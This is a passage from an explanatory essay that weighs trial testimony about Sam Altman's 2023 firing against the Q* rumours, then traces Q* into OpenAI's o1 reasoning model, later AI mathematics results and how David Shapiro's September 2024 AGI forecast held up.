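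Yet Murati also wanted Altman to stay. She testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She was the first person to sign the staff letter demanding his return. Toner found her "remarkably passive" after the firing and thought she was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising "that she was the wind". Toner also found her uninterested in telling her team that her complaints had helped to cause the firing.

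The two accounts are compatible, because a manager can document a chief executive's faults without wanting the board to dismiss him that week. But much of the written case against Altman came through Murati, and once she would not defend the decision, few others inside OpenAI could. When she testified, she was running her own AI start-up.

### Altman's answer

Altman rejected the central accusation, telling the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Under cross-examination, he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and added that he felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider, *Altman testifies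 in OpenAI trial fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*).

Altman was defending his job and reputation shortly before a planned IPO, so his denials need support from other sources. WilmerHale's finding that the directors never gave him a chance to respond provides some. But four former colleagues swore that he had lied to or misled them, and they did not all want the same outcome, since Murati had wanted him to keep his job.

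The jury did not settle the question. The News' *Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late* reports that jurors unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case before they could consider the merits.

### The four explanations compared

In November 2023, people attributed Altman's firing to a secret breakthrough, a dispute over safety and speed, a struggle for control, or a loss of trust in his honesty. There is no record that Shapiro held any of these views. But he did treat the mystery around the firing as a clue about Q*, and the later testimony makes that clue very weak.

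None of the four directors who voted to fire Altman is on record, under oath or in public, as saying that Q* played a part. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, and that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal since at least November 2022, months before the first reports of any Q* breakthrough, and he attributed the timing to the board's make-up. The nearest link is Pachocki, whom The Information had named as one of two researchers who built Q*, but the complaint involving him was about who would run what. Lawyers may never have asked the directors about Q*, the published deposition is incomplete, and D'Angelo is not on Heath's list of people whose depositions the court unsealed. Still, if a discovery had frightened the directors into acting, it is hard to see why they would leave it out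 while defending a decision that led to three of them losing their seats.

The safety explanation is partly right. WilmerHale rejected it in its review, and Murati described her own concerns as managerial. But Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". One way to reconcile this with the review is that the directors felt they could no longer believe what Altman told them about safety, but did not think a particular product was too dangerous or that research was moving too fast. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, made a similar distinction at the trial. He said a board could not accept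 a false claim that no safety review was required, even if the model turned out to be safe.

A struggle for control explains the timing best. Sutskever waited for a favourable majority, and Altman was trying to remove a director who belonged to it. If Toner had left, the other three would still have held three of five votes, but if an ally of Altman's had then replaced her, they would have held only three of six. OpenAI's lawyers also raised the board's talks with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever said that he opposed the idea and that Toner seemed the most supportive, but he didn't know which side had proposed it. Lopatto reported that Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". These talks took place after the firing, so they are better evidence of how badly the directors needed a successor than of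 why they had dismissed Altman.

Loss of trust is the best-supported motive, and it was the reason the directors gave on the day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all described it under oath, and WilmerHale reached the same conclusion. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. The witnesses are not fully independent, because so much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati. But the directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT. They could reasonably have lost confidence in Altman even if some of the memo was wrong, though checking it before they voted would have strengthened their case.

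## What Q* became and what happened to the AGI forecast

Q* very probably became part of the research behind o1, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers). OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, in the month by which Shapiro had expected AGI.

### From Q* to Strawberry to o1

Altman came close to confirming Q* in an interview with The Verge on 29 November 2023, a week after his return. When asked about it, he would not comment on "that unfortunate leak". The word "leak" suggests that at least some of the reporting was true, but it doesn't indicate which parts.

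On 12 July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing reasoning technology under the code name Strawberry, and that the project had formerly been called Q*. This time its reporters had seen an internal document about the project. Two people also told them about demonstrations earlier that year in which Q* answered science and mathematics questions that the public models could not. Reuters did not name its sources, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied in general terms without mentioning Strawberry.

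The link from Strawberry to o1 is firmer because a named insider made it. On the day o1 was released, Noam Brown posted on X that it came from OpenAI's effort to build models capable of "truly general reasoning", and gave a strawberry emoji as its other name. Two newsletters from that month, The Singularity Monthly's *AI's Dawn of Reason* (2024) and *What if AGI happens and nobody notices?*, trace o1 back to Q*. Both present this as rumour, and the second cites the November 2023 Reuters story, so they are weak independent confirmation.

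OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 is better evidence. It includes Sutskever, Brown, Hunter Lightman, Jakub Pachocki and Lukasz Kaiser, the people the clues from November 2023 had pointed to. Shapiro had picked out Sutskever and Brown.

Q* may not have been a single discovery. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company really started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021. By his account, the system that reportedly alarmed some researchers in 2023 was one stage in a programme that had already run for about two years and needed roughly another year to become a product.

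### How o1 learned to reason

McGrew explains the idea with multiplication. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers with a scratch pad, but not if they have to answer immediately. Early language models had no scratch pad. They did a limited amount of computation for each word and could not revise it afterward. A model that first writes out a chain of thought can do more computation on a hard problem and refer back to its intermediate results.

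Researchers already knew that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. With o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model better at reasoning this way. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. McGrew says people mostly publish finished work, so the model had little human thinking to copy and had to find good ways of thinking by itself.

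According to OpenAI's announcement, o1 learned to spot its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck. Catching mistakes matters a lot in a long solution. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 95% of the time, it will complete all 20 without an error in only about 36% of attempts. If it catches and fixes four out of five of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and it succeeds about 82% of the time.

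OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem contest for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o had been OpenAI's best general model until then, and o1-preview was an early version of o1.

| Model and method | Average AIME score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 45% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer of 64 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 as chosen by a scoring model | 93% |

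The score in the last row comes from using the approach of the May 2023 paper on process supervision, and is 19 points higher than o1's score on a single attempt. That single-attempt score is 62 points above GPT-4o's, so most of the improvement came from the model itself. OpenAI also found that scores kept rising with more training and more thinking time, though each further gain required several times as much computing. That September, the public could use o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, but not the full o1.

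Lightman and colleagues had written that the natural next step was to train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so Shapiro was right to treat their paper as a clue. OpenAI did not disclose whether it rewarded o1 for each correct step, which is called process supervision, or only for correct answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that process supervision was not essential. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training a model with rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format, which raised its AIME score from 16% to 71%.

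### Shapiro's forecast during 2024

Shapiro sounded less confident about the pace of AI as his deadline approached. My Podcast Data preserves the original dates of his videos from that summer, but his arguments can be inferred only from the titles. On 17 June 2024 he released "AI progress SLOWING DOWN! Bad news for E/ACC, good news for SAFETY!" (E/ACC is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible). He returned to the slowdown on 8 July. Two days later he asked, "Will we get UBI before AGI?" (UBI is universal basic income), which suggests he didn't think AGI had already arrived.

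He returned to Q* on 14 July, two days after the Reuters report, with "OpenAI Strawberry Leak ― My First Thoughts ― Q* is back???". By 8 August he was wondering whether Q* had leaked as an anonymous chatbot called sus-column-r, and warning that "Strawberry might be rotten!" The chatbot turned out to be an early version of Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 29 July he released year-by-year predictions for 2024 to 2030, and on 4 September a list of milestones he expected over the next 20 years.

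Shapiro neither withdraws nor defends the September 2024 date in any of these titles. The technology blog NextBigFuture reports that he later gave 2027 to 2030 for transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a different test from AGI, so the two dates do not show exactly how far his forecast moved.

Shapiro was half right about a slowdown. McGrew agrees that pre-training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, has diminishing returns. He says a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the computing used to train it. If ten times the computing produces one step of improvement, a second step requires a hundred times the original amount. But reasoning gave the laboratories a second way to improve their models, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,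 describes faster progress after 2024. Shapiro had identified this line of research in November 2023, but he became pessimistic about progress three months before OpenAI released the first product based on it.

### Raspberry

Shapiro posted two videos about o1 on 13 September, the day after its release. One, "OpenAI Strawberry's Innards", was about how the model worked. The other was a livestream whose title listed prompting methods, teams of models and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples). He seems to have thought outsiders could get some of the same results with models they already had.

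He also started a project to try it. AI Masterclass lists a video called "An Open Source attempt to recreate Strawberry, Introducing Raspberry", and *Raspberry* is on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name daveshap, which Shapiro also uses on Substack. The project aimed to build a "toy dataset" for teaching language models to reason. A model was to write 500 difficult questions. According to MathGov's copy of *Raspberry*, they would cover fields from medicine to software development and call for mathematics, coding, logic and planning. Models would then write out their reasoning and criticize their own answers, according to SourcePulse's *Raspberry*.

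Raspberry would have taught a model to imitate reasoning that existing models could already produce, whereas o1 improved by trial and error. Imitation can work when the examples are good enough. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 worked examples, and the model scored 57% on the 2024 AIME. But those examples came from a Google reasoning model that outsiders did not have when o1 came out. Raspberry's repository records only nine sets of changes, and there is no sign that the project produced a model to compare with o1.

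### Mathematics and the Word2Vec comparison

Shapiro's claim that Q* might matter more than Word2Vec looks much better now than it did in 2023. McGrew expects people in 2035 to see three ideas as fundamental to ever more intelligent machines: language models built on transformers, larger-scale pre-training, and reasoning. Word2Vec is not on his list. He led the research at OpenAI, so he has reason to rate reasoning highly, but Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released their own reasoning models within months.

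He was right about the importance of mathematics too. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2024) quotes, compared working with o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The model could reach a correct solution with many hints, but did not come up with the key ideas. That was far beyond the grade-school problems Reuters had described ten months earlier.

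Two years later AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most. On Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to separate the best models.

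In September 2026 OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), AI agents found the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for a result of that kind was about 2054.

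The weak point in the argument from Q* to AGI was whether success in mathematics carries over to work that is harder to grade. McGrew says that training on mathematics also makes a model better at legal reasoning, so some of the ability transfers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still treats the gap between clean problems and messy work as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. People are trying to measure the gap with experiments such as a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

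### Encryption

There is still no evidence for the rumour that Q* broke AES-192. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher or produced a message that Q* decrypted.

Shapiro does not seem to have been very alarmed. WinBuzzer lists code-breaking among the points he stressed, but in at least one video he treated it as a hypothetical question and gave a reassuring answer. The video's title, as listed by AI Masterclass, includes "What if Q* broke cybersecurity? How would we adapt?" and ends "Here's why it's probably fine". It also mentions "P≠NP", the conjecture that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. Modern encryption relies on a similar gap, because a key must be easy to use and very hard to find.

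AI has since helped people break records against a different cipher, RSA. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how engineers using AI coding agents raised the public record from 829 bits to 896 in September 2026. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Mathematicians have known for decades how to find them much faster than by trying every possibility, and the agents adapted existing software that does this. An AES key is a random string of digits, not a product that can be factored, so progress against RSA does not make the story about Q* more likely to be true.

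### Self-improvement

The third rumoured ability of Q* was evaluating and improving itself. o1 did this in a narrow sense, since it learned from its own successes and failures, but people designed the training, chose the problems and decided what to reward. Shapiro made a similar distinction in an August 2024 video, where he asked whether AI had just invented recursive self-improvement and answered "Sort of, but not really".

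In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is roughly right, a system that took charge of its own development in 2023 would have been more than two years ahead of Anthropic's models.

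Other evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), and a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. The following month, however, the laboratory's chief said that AI's help in building newer AI was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

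### AGI by September 2024

Shapiro left no written definition of AGI with his forecast, so it is fairest to try a generous standard first. In December 2024 an OpenAI employee, Vahid Kazemi, claimed that the company had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this even clearer, Futurism reported. He meant AI that was better than most people at most tasks, not better than every person at every task. If Shapiro meant the same, he can argue that his forecast came true within days of o1's release.

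Even this is doubtful. Kazemi had an interest in his employer's success, and o1-preview could not use tools, as McGrew points out, so it could advise someone on a spreadsheet but not open one. Thompson (2024), writing in *The Memo*, was enthusiastic about o1 but raised his running estimate of progress towards AGI only from 76% to 81%.

The forecast clearly failed by the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. A model that could not operate software was not a "highly autonomous" system, and it did not outperform people at most economically valuable work.

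The much stronger models of late 2026 probably didn't meet that standard either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None did any of the tasks as well as Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the level expected of employees and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble recognising which findings mattered. One organisation's tasks are a small sample of the economy, but a mathematics test with a single right answer would not reveal these weaknesses. Todd adds that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP, though that may partly be because companies adopt new technology slowly.

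By the charter's definition, Shapiro was more than two years too early. His error was unusual, because Todd finds that most people, including expert forecasters, expected too little of AI over the 18 months to October 2026. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, whose six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. If Shapiro's 18 months were extended by the same factor of up to three, his deadline would be as late as September 2027.

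His recent work is about what follows AGI. In *Post-labor Economics explained in 10 minutes*, posted on 27 September 2026, two years after his deadline, Shapiro (2026) promotes his book *Labor Zero* and describes how money and power "will work in the age of full automation". The future tense suggests that he thinks full automation is still to come, but he could also think AGI has already arrived, since the two beliefs are compatible under Kazemi's definition.
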